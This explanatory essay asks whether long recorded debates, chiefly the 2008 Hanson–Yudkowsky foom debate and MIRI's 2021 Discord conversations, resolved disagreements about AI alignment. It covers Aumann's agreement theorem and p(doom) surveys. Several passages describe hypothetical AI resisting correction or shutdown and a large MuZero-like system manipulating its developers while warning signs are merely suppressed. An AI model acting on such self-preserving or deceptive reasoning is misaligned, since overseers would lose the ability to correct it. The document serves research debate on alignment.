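# Do long recorded dialogues resolve disagreements about AI alignment?

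## What it would mean for a dialogue to resolve a disagreement

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard this is and what would happen if they failed. Some expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, while others put the chance near zero. Since 2008, people on different sides of the dispute have argued with each other at length and published the record. Whether those dialogues resolved anything depends on which of at least five reasonable definitions of "resolve" is used.

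### The dispute over alignment

The argument for expecting catastrophe is roughly that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, without knowing what goals it will have. They train their systems on data and feedback instead of writing out the behaviour by hand, and they can't reliably check which goals the training has produced. A system with almost any long-term goal would do better at it by staying switched on and acquiring resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. So a system with slightly wrong goals might resist correction, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long made this argument, predicted that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong.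 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a more conditional version from Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI. Without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and then "most people could die".

Sceptics reject different steps of this argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% of the experts agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field found that answers of this kind were correlated, and he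 describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The camps still overlap, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some sceptics also worry a good deal about other dangers from AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of the systems through which people will get their information.

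People in the field often summarize their position as p(doom), their subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a range from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Most researchers fall between these extremes. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published AI papers, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many people are also both hopeful and afraid. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026, nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity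 within five years, while almost half expected AI's long-run effect to be good.

Data has not yet narrowed this disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), and that the estimates rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement about events that have never happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities in AI models, but finds the evidence insufficient to determine reliably whether, and how, today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control.

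Much of this dispute offers no proof or experiment for a journal referee to check. Several of the people who started it worked outside universities and wrote on blogs, and a live exchange lets an opponent object to a step before others depend on it. This probably helps explain why the argument takes place in blog posts, recordings and chat logs as well as journal papers. *2021 MIRI Conversations*, for example, collects chatroom conversations that Bensinger edited and posted with links to audio versions. Arguing in these formats loses some readers. Field cites interviews with around 100 AI experts in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by their colleagues to philosophical material. In Field's own sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

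### Five outcomes

A dialogue between people who disagree might have any of these results:

- The participants converge, which means that the gap between their stated beliefs narrows. The obvious check is to ask each of them for a probability before and after.
- They identify a crux: a claim such that a person would change their mind on the main question if they changed their mind on the claim. (Double crux is a conversational method of searching for a crux that both parties share.)
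- They agree on a test. Somebody restates the vague disagreement as a question with a checkable answer and a date, a step known as operationalisation, and each side commits to a prediction.
- Readers or listeners update, that is, they change their stated belief or probability after following the argument.
- Someone writes new work because of it, for instance a paper that would not otherwise exist.

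A dialogue can easily achieve one of these without the others. Two people can converge out of politeness or fatigue without finding what divided them. They can agree on a test whose result would not change either person's mind on the main question, which is tempting when the most important questions have no early answer. An audience can move towards one speaker while neither speaker changes their mind. A dialogue that everyone found frustrating may still lead someone to write a good essay. Even when two people do converge, they may both be wrong.

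Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Omar, talk for an afternoon and discover that their disagreement about existential catastrophe depends entirely on the claim that a system which behaves well while its makers can check it will stop behaving well once it is far more capable than they are. They agree that the chance of catastrophe is 90% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. Ruth gives the claim 80% and Omar gives it 20%, which puts her at 73% on catastrophe (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5%) and him at 22%. They have found a perfect crux, since nothing else divides them, but they are still 51 points apart. Ruth bases her 80% on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. Omar bases his 20% on years of watching models become easier to direct as they improved. Neither can name an observation, available before such a system exists, that the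 other would accept as decisive. Meanwhile, a student who listened to the conversation, and who had never considered the claim separately, may have changed her mind completely.

### Why talk might be expected to produce agreement

A well-known theorem gives a reason to find Ruth and Omar's situation odd. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for everything before either learns anything private. Each then receives some private information and revises by the rules of probability to get a posterior probability for some event A. Aumann proved that if these two posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal, however different the information behind them.

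"Common knowledge" is a demanding condition. Each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann gives a small case with four equally likely states of the world in which one person's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, but they still disagree because one of them cannot be sure that the other knows his posterior.

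The proof starts from the smallest set of possible states that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides this set into cells of states she cannot tell apart. Her posterior for A is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in every cell, and the probability of A across the whole set is therefore also q₁. The same reasoning applied to the second person's cells gives q₂. Both are the probability of A in the same set under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

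Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where two people begin by treating every bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and says 1/3. When they exchange numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many tosses the other has had. Someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so the number alone does not show how much evidence it is based on, and one exchange may not be enough. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two such reasoners with finitely many possible pieces of information will reach agreement if they take turns announcing their probabilities and revise them each time. It also showed that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in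 which both repeat their conflicting figures until the last round and then agree.

Two people can therefore reason perfectly through a long exchange without either visibly changing position. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later went further in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), arguing that any finite conversation can be given a context in which it is rational, "no matter how crazy it sounds". A transcript alone therefore cannot show that either party reasoned badly.

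People arguing about alignment fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways. They do not obviously share a prior, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) single out that assumption as the problematic one in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Sharing a prior would not be quite enough, because the parties must also commonly know what that prior is. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* separates these two conditions, and the usual defence of common priors supports only the first. Honest probabilities are also hard to make common knowledge when the parties half suspect each other of posturing. The theorem also needs people who calculate without error and trust each other to do so. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions nevertheless "disagree heartily", and he suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic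 bias.

Aumann's theorem is also hard to apply to this subject in particular. It assumes that two people differ only in what they have observed, and that each immediately sees every implication of their information. Ruth and Omar have read the same papers but disagree about what the papers imply, so the theorem doesn't cover their disagreement.

Writers differ on how much disputants are to blame when a disagreement persists. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson take it as a robust result that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree, and they attribute typical disagreement partly to each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. (Hanson was one of the two parties to the 2008 debate on AI.) Bostrom and colleagues are more forgiving, writing that disagreements about a project's value often persist after everyone has been thoroughly briefed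 and has had the chance to deliberate together.

The theory suggests that exchanging evidence can work where exchanging probabilities is useless. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their results match. Both say one in six, and they learn nothing by repeating it. If Alice says that she rolled a six, Bob knows at once whether the results match. People also seem to respond differently to the two kinds of exchange. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They discounted information that reached them through other people's actions, but not information presented to them directly. On this account, a dialogue in which the parties explain their reasons should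 do better than an exchange of p(doom) estimates, provided they can convey those reasons to each other.

### What a participant should expect beforehand

A second piece of probability theory comes up constantly in these dialogues, often as an accusation. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave that name to a rule that statisticians know, as LessWrong's reference entry on it points out, as the law of total expectation. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing some evidence, with each weighted by how likely they think it is. For a claim H and a possible observation E:

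P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Suppose that someone does, after all, devise an experiment that bears on Ruth and Omar's claim. Omar, at 20%, thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a bad result, which would take him to 80%, and a four-in-five chance of a good result, which would take him to 5%:

0.2 × 80% = 16%, and 0.8 × 5% = 4%.
16% + 4% = 20%, which is where he started.

He thinks a small move down is likely and a large move up is unlikely, and the two cancel on average. If he were confident that a year of debate would leave him more worried, he ought to be more worried already. The rule limits only the average change he expects, so it allows large changes of mind in individual cases.

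It also means that two people may go into a long conversation both sincerely predicting convergence, but each expecting the other to do most of the moving. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that the experiment has an 80% chance of a bad result if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A bad result would then take Ruth from 80% to about 98%, and a good one would take her down to about 46%. Omar thinks a good result is far more likely, so he expects Ruth to end up at about 56% on average. Ruth thinks a bad result is more likely than not, so she expects Omar to end up at about 54% on average. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, and neither has made an error.

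### Limits of the evidence

There are only a handful of long recorded dialogues, and the people in them chose to take part. Someone willing to spend hours arguing with an opponent in public may be unusually open to persuasion, or may have more reputation than most to lose by changing their mind. Either way, they are a poor guide to researchers in general. There is also no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have come to believe over the same months without the dialogues.

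That gap is serious because opinion in this field moves with events. Field warns that survey results from a few years ago may no longer hold, and cites evidence that the release of ChatGPT changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, after he accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Anyone who stated a probability in August and another in October had lived through that in between. News can also bring two people's estimates closer without either persuading the other. If alarming results raise everyone's estimates, a person at 10% can rise much further than a person at 95%.

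Stated beliefs are also hard to measure. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at about 50%, while Axios gives his estimate of the chance of human extinction as 10% to 20%. He may have changed his mind, or he may have answered two different questions, since "doom" sometimes means only extinction and sometimes, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* records, also includes permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The gap of thirty points or more is larger than many of the shifts in belief that a dialogue might produce.

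## The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate of 2008 and its long aftermath

Between June and December 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate how advanced AI would arrive. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book of about 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), together with the transcript of a live rematch from 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not converge, although they had an unusually strong reason to expect to, since both believed, in the spirit of Aumann's theorem, that two rational people should not knowingly go on disagreeing.

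### Two theories of how AI would grow

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much when the debate began. In a November 2008 post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed the views he thought they shared: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

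Yudkowsky's argument started from optimisation, by which he meant the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of possibilities. Natural selection and human engineers both do this. He distinguished the process that searches for designs from the designs it produces. The products of evolution, such as cats, mostly did not improve evolution itself, though he counted sex as one of a few exceptions because it changed how selection works. Scientists built on each other's discoveries, but the human brain stayed much the same. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would be different, because its improvements would also improve the process that made them.

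Yudkowsky described this as folding a graph in on itself. Suppose a worker of fixed ability makes steady progress, y = t. If the speed of the work instead depends on the progress made so far, dy/dt = y, and the straight line becomes an exponential. If fixed ability would have produced y = t², folding gives dy/dt = y², which, starting from y = 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time. But y = log t gives dy/dt = log y, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. Yudkowsky accepted that the folded curve need not rise steeply. He expected an AI below some threshold of ability to make no real progress and one above it to take off within weeks or even hours. As evidence that returns would not shrink too fast, he cited human evolution, in which roughly constant selection pressure had produced people without needing exponentially more time for each step.

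Yudkowsky also had to explain why the gains would stay with one AI. He pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 built systems of such different designs that nothing one system learned was much use to another. He argued that an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI written differently.

Unlike most critics of this scenario, who objected to its speed, Hanson expected very fast growth himself. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The pattern suggested to him that another was due, perhaps within the century, after which the economy would double every week to month. But he doubted that one project would capture most of the benefit. Early farmers and industrialists had gained far less over their rivals than the first living things had, and he attributed this mainly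 to information leaking more easily to competitors. He also thought that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a later post included in the book, he compared a mind to a city. He argued that a city works well only when a great many details are right, so nobody expects a sudden theory of cities to make one city vastly better than the rest.

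### The same examples, read differently

Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could ever take over the world by improving itself, this one had an excellent start. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison, because he thought Engelbart's tools had made the engineers only slightly better at making the next tools. He likened the tools to bonds that pay so little interest that the owner can't buy many more.

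Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about farming. Hanson saw it as one of the great accelerations in history. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. On reflection, he thought it mattered because it allowed many more brains to exist and freed some people to specialise.

The sharpest exchange concerned Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired it and found it reasonable that its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky said that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing every English name in the database with a random label, and thought the program could then do almost nothing except perhaps count and check some simple logic. Hanson replied that doing the same to a person would destroy their ability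 to hold a conversation.

### A dispute over which abstractions to trust

Hanson recognized early that he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they relied on different abstractions. Hanson's came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many kinds of system, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others had used. Yudkowsky agreed that they were grouping events differently, but he thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. He preferred to reason about causes. Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, depended on engineers who think at human speed, so he saw little reason to extend the same trend to a world where machines did the engineering.

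An exchange that began in June 2008 is a good test of this diagnosis. Hanson derived predictions from Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the searching process matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found little sign of this. Humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, and writing could hardly have caused farming when so few people could write. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him. In November he added that it had never occurred to him to derive predictions of that kind, and he objected to using growth rates as the measure. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but use 10% more energy, and the wolf population would then fall even though the design had improved.

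The diagnosis fits this debate, because the two men were looking at the same history and could not agree on what to measure in it. Yudkowsky's wolf is a fair objection to counting heads, but it left him with no other way to test his own theory. Hanson had asked him in June why anyone should worry that the next such change would speed things up if earlier ones had not reliably done so. That seems to me the best question in the exchange, and Yudkowsky's later appeals to the complexity of evolution did not fully answer it.

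Hanson's theory was also hard to refute. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of growth rates stopped, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. This was sensible with only four earlier accelerations as evidence, but it meant that the end of the series would have counted only weakly against his theory. By Hanson's own figures, the initial gap between the two men was not enormous. An observation ten times as likely in a world heading for foom as in one that wasn't would have raised his probability of foom from 1% to about 9%, but he and Yudkowsky had not agreed on what such an observation would be.

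The dispute about Cyc doesn't fit the diagnosis so well. Whatever they thought of economics, people could eventually see whether AI developers ended up using a hand-built store of facts. In December 2008 Yudkowsky offered a broader explanation for why such arguments last. He wrote that if two rational people still disagree after their first exchange, the real sources of the disagreement are probably hard to put into words or bring into the open, such as professional habits, intuitions or pride. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, later said their talks had met the same obstacle as the debate with Hanson.

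### The live debate of 2011

In June 2011 the two men argued in person at a private event at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson opposed it. His own post about the evening, which commenters discuss in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, gives the audience vote:

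| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| After | 32 | 33 | 65 |

Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and added that contrarians usually win such debates. The vote is even weaker evidence than these caveats suggest. Yudkowsky's share fell from 53% to 49%, but 20 fewer people voted the second time. It is possible that nobody changed sides, since thirteen of his supporters and seven of Hanson's could have stopped voting. One commenter suggested that some people had left early, then added, citing the recording, that more people had become undecided. If indecision explains the drop, the debate's main effect was to make listeners less sure, which comparing the two sides' votes would not show. The final margin was a single vote, and the voters were guests of a trading firm, not a random sample of any wider population.

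### What each man said afterwards

In December 2008, shortly before the exchange ended, Hanson published "Wrapping Up", a list of what he saw as the key unresolved issues, according to the one-line summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Wrapping Up*. In "What I Think, If Not Why", one of his closing posts, Yudkowsky repeated that intelligence is about architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. The live debate did not lead them to agree either. In his post about it, Hanson still thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

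They did concede some smaller points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later blog post that scores both men's predictions from the book, reports that by 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little information or store it in the wrong format. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that developers of chess programs had benefited from sharing techniques, but he still thought that improvements generally would not spread easily.

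Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the evidence that came later. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky claimed a Go program from Google's DeepMind as evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero had learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it was better than any human. Hanson had stressed the importance of accumulated knowledge in 2008, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and built a stronger program. Yudkowsky also noted how fast this had happened without any recursive self-improvement. But he admitted that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained that reality had turned out more extreme than his position. This may be true, but it also means that he counted a result he had bet against as support.

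Hanson had already replied to an earlier claim of this kind about Go. He said that a small team can, in rare cases, make a large, sudden gain in a single product such as a Go program. But he argued that an AI competent at nearly every task in an economy would be more like a nation, which grows steadily because it pools the work of many teams. He said he might be persuaded by a formal dataset of software projects in which some class of AI programs stood out for large, sudden and unusually general gains. This is a real attempt to name a test, though his opponents would have to do a lot of research first. He added that he had never put the chance of local foom at zero, but thought it got too much attention.

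Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, renewed the argument. Yudkowsky told Ngo that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had a simple design and could do many different things, and he recalled arguing in 2008 that humans design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The scorer searched the book for that argument and couldn't find it. Language models also fit Hanson's view in an important way, since developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. People can therefore still side with Yudkowsky if they think Go is the better guide to general intelligence, but may side with Hanson if they look at language models.

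*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* slightly favours Hanson on the predictions that were easier to judge. It compares how much the 15 years after the debate would have surprised each man's readers. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and right to expect AI before whole-brain emulations (software copies of scanned human brains), which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, which made it easy for developers to transfer learned material and improvements between systems. He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, but the next decade's progress depended on enormous increases in computing power. I would not put much weight on the overall result, since one blogger chose and worded the predictions, a reviewer in the comments thought several of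 the interpretations were mistaken, and none of the predictions is about the main event Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about part of his original story by the time he spoke to Ngo. He now thought that developers might reach human level or beyond by building larger systems, without recursive self-improvement, and he found it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. He credited the performance of the new systems for this change, not Hanson's arguments. He told Ngo that his main failure in the debate had been to let an audience that took Hanson seriously influence him, and that he had spent too little time asking whether reality might be more extreme than his own position.

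There is little sign that Hanson changed his position on the main question. George Mason University's list of his appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes an April 2023 podcast titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". The scorer gives Hanson's chance of doom as under 1% and Yudkowsky's as over 99%, but adds that they seem to mean different things by "doom". Those figures are also for a different question from the one in "Setting the Stage", so we can't use them to tell whether the gap has grown since 2008.

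The debate was more productive as a source of further writing. Yudkowsky restated his case in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI included in the book. Haggstrom (2013), reviewing the book on his blog, found the report more rigorous and systematic than the original posts and thought it well worth reading after them. Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist case from Hanson, partly because machine learning had advanced much faster than the brain emulations Hanson expected.

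## The MIRI conversations of 2021 and 2022

In September 2021 MIRI set up several channels on Discord, a chat service, where Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers could argue about how hard alignment is. The conversations ran until late November. MIRI published the last log at the end of February 2022 and then invited readers to question the participants. Yudkowsky and his opponents understood each other's arguments better by then, but there is little sign that any of them had changed their mind about the size of the danger.

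### How the conversations worked

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, moderated the first conversation, between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo on 5 September. They typed in sessions of about 90 minutes, and spectators could comment during the breaks. Ngo and Soares also kept running summaries in shared documents, where others added replies. The editors fixed typos, reworded a few confusing sentences and moved some messages into a clearer order, but they removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to be cited. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". One reader, citing LessWrong's count, put the series at 198,846 words and asked whether anyone planned to summarise it.

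Yudkowsky's three main opponents were Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest. Other participants included Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate; Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast when human-level AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains; and Holden Karnofsky, who defended her method. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined some of the discussions.

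Yudkowsky opened by saying that alignment is extremely difficult. He expected that once developers could build dangerously superhuman AI, a few of them would have between three months and two years before the technology reached someone who would destroy the world with it. In that time one of them would have to use AI for a "pivotal act", meaning an action drastic enough to prevent this. His stand-in example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips used for AI. (He said he did not actually plan to do this and had a safer act in mind.)

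Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard, but he expected AIs to be doing most of that work by the time it was needed. Shah thought that many safety proposals were neither clearly safe nor clearly doomed. Christiano expected AI's impact to grow gradually and predictably, and he and Yudkowsky spent much of their time discussing that question and looking for a bet.

The format had no step for recording participants' probabilities before and after the conversations, so readers have to infer any change in views from what the participants wrote. Ngo did ask Yudkowsky how likely it was that a "miracle" would save humanity, using Yudkowsky's word for a lucky failure of his own model. Yudkowsky said he would probably not publish such a number, but then said it was below 10%.

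### Ngo and Yudkowsky on consequentialism

Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to perform a pivotal act must in some way search through possible courses of action and choose those whose results score highly. He called this "consequentialism", meaning a way of choosing actions rather than the moral theory. Soares explained the danger by comparing a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target in all conditions, the plan has to refocus the beam through fog and redirect it around mirrors. People who try to switch the AI off are like the fog, and people who try to change its goals are like the mirrors. The AI's developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create themselves, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

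Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to produce this kind of search whether or not developers wanted it. A system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one, because the skill is the same. He thought proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people overlap in a similar way, and that someone who doesn't know what these skills have in common will keep imagining that an AI could have one without the others.

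Ngo doubted that the skills had to develop together. He thought humans seek power largely because they evolved by acting and surviving in the world. A system trained mainly to make predictions would have little use for goals, so it might understand the world better than people do and still be much less inclined to act on it. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this because it could do various reasoning tasks without pursuing much of anything. If AIs could far exceed human ability before they became dangerous, people could use them to solve alignment.

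Yudkowsky granted part of this. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He thought a shallow system might plausibly find the proof by combining a vast memory for patterns with a very deep search. But he knew of no pivotal act that consists only of proving theorems. He thought alignment research was much more like science, where a system must form hypotheses about the real world and may have to design experiments, which already involves choosing actions for their consequences.

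Ngo replied that a system can have a little of this ability without having a lot. He imagined an AI that runs experiments well for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky thought limits like this were worth using, but he did not trust them to hold. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then handled about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. He said his argument also relied on the premise that training data might determine how much of the ability a system acquires, which he did not expect Yudkowsky to accept.

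When they resumed on 14 September, Ngo turned to Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky's early writing had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, and AI had then advanced a long way without it. Ngo thought that consequentialism might also prove to be a powerful idea that mattered less than expected once the messy details of real systems came in. Yudkowsky answered that his old argument had not been wrong about its own subject, which was how an already capable AI could go much further by improving itself. He said that something more boring, training on far more computing power, had produced impressive results first. Ngo objected that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people should learn to state such assumptions. But he saw no reason to expect the next surprise to overturn consequentialism in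 particular, and compared expecting that to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball was right.

They then discussed how anyone else could check the idea. Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were good evidence for expected utility theory, the mathematics of choosing whatever has the best results on average. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence, because people had reached the Moon with brains that evolved for running around. He also said that Ngo would need to do exercises to share his concept of utility, but that he didn't know how to set them.

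In comments on the published log, Ngo explained why this left him stuck. Yudkowsky could look at a case and recognise consequentialism in it, but Ngo could not. He compared his position to hearing the investor George Soros say that some event confirmed Soros's own theory of markets. He asked for impressive predictions made in advance, to help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful, when the proper question is whether the planets move as the equations describe. Ngo replied that calculus applies so clearly to planets that this sort of confusion can hardly arise, but that evolutionary theory needs more care, because people can easily apply its central idea to cultural evolution in a confused way. That left them without an agreed test, much as Yudkowsky and Hanson had been in 2008.

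Ngo had good reason to ask Yudkowsky for evidence. Yudkowsky was right that mathematics does not need a record of successful predictions, but his conclusion depends on an engineering claim, that current methods will produce dangerous planning before they produce AIs useful enough to help with alignment. That claim could be false even if expected utility theory has no flaws. Ngo's own view was no easier to test, though. He said he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's model rather than make specific claims of his own.

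### Shah and Yudkowsky on what generalises

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) begins with a summary of Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo that Shah had drafted for his newsletter. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things with someone else. Shah asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a lot, or hardly at all because he had several independent arguments. He was in effect asking whether the argument was a crux, but the emails printed in the log don't include an answer.

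Yudkowsky had a theory about why other people were more optimistic than he was. They described helpful AI so vaguely, he thought, that they could picture something powerful when asked about its power and something harmless when asked about its safety. He challenged Shah to say what a safe, narrow AI would actually do for alignment research. Shah gave three main examples:

- An AI could inspect a neural network and give its parts names that people understand.
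- It could go on to rewrite the network as readable computer code.
- It could search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, which developers could use for testing or further training.

Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and said that about 5% of such ideas usually work. He objected that better transparency would provide stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people, without giving anyone a way to stop the planning. Shah pointed out that his third example did change the system. He found it useful to separate the different meanings of "AI helping with alignment", but concluded that vagueness about them did not cause his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

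Shah had the same complaint about stories of doom, so Yudkowsky supplied one about a much larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by building its own model of how they work. Developers train it on video games, text, images, puzzles and robots. It eventually works out that some of its problems involve the creatures that produce text, and it starts manipulating them, much as it learned to deal with enemies in a game. The developers recognise this as a warning sign, but they can only suppress the sign, not fix its cause. Meanwhile, the technology becomes easier for others to build. Shah accepted most of the story assuming the system had a bad goal, but he wanted to know why it would have one.

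Yudkowsky answered that capability would generalise to new situations while corrigibility would not. Corrigibility is his term for the properties that would stop an AI from turning on its makers even if they had not built it exactly right, such as letting them correct it or shut it down. Developers can safely train these properties only while the AI is too weak to do damage and people can still judge its answers, and a pivotal act lies far outside that training. Yudkowsky expected the AI's planning to still work there, as human thinking still worked when people went from the savannah to space, but expected its corrigibility to fail.

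Shah agreed that there was no particular reason for such a system to be safe, but he saw no strong reason for it to be unsafe either. He suggested that what people want might be natural enough for an AI to learn from the safe examples alone. He also reversed the car comparison, arguing that nobody would believe that training a robot only on blue cars guarantees that it will drive red ones badly. In the same way, a situation being new does not by itself show that good behaviour will break down in it.

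Soares expected the difference because thinking that works across many subjects helps with almost every task, so training rewards it constantly, and because it has a simple mathematical structure. Human values, he argued, have no such simple structure and are much further from what most tasks reward. Yudkowsky cited evolution, which selected people strictly for passing on their genes but did not make them want to do that. MIRI had also tried and failed to describe an AI that pursues goals effectively, lets people shut it down, and doesn't try to make them shut it down. Shah replied that text on the internet contains a lot of information about human values, and that what training on human feedback rewards is not very far from those values.

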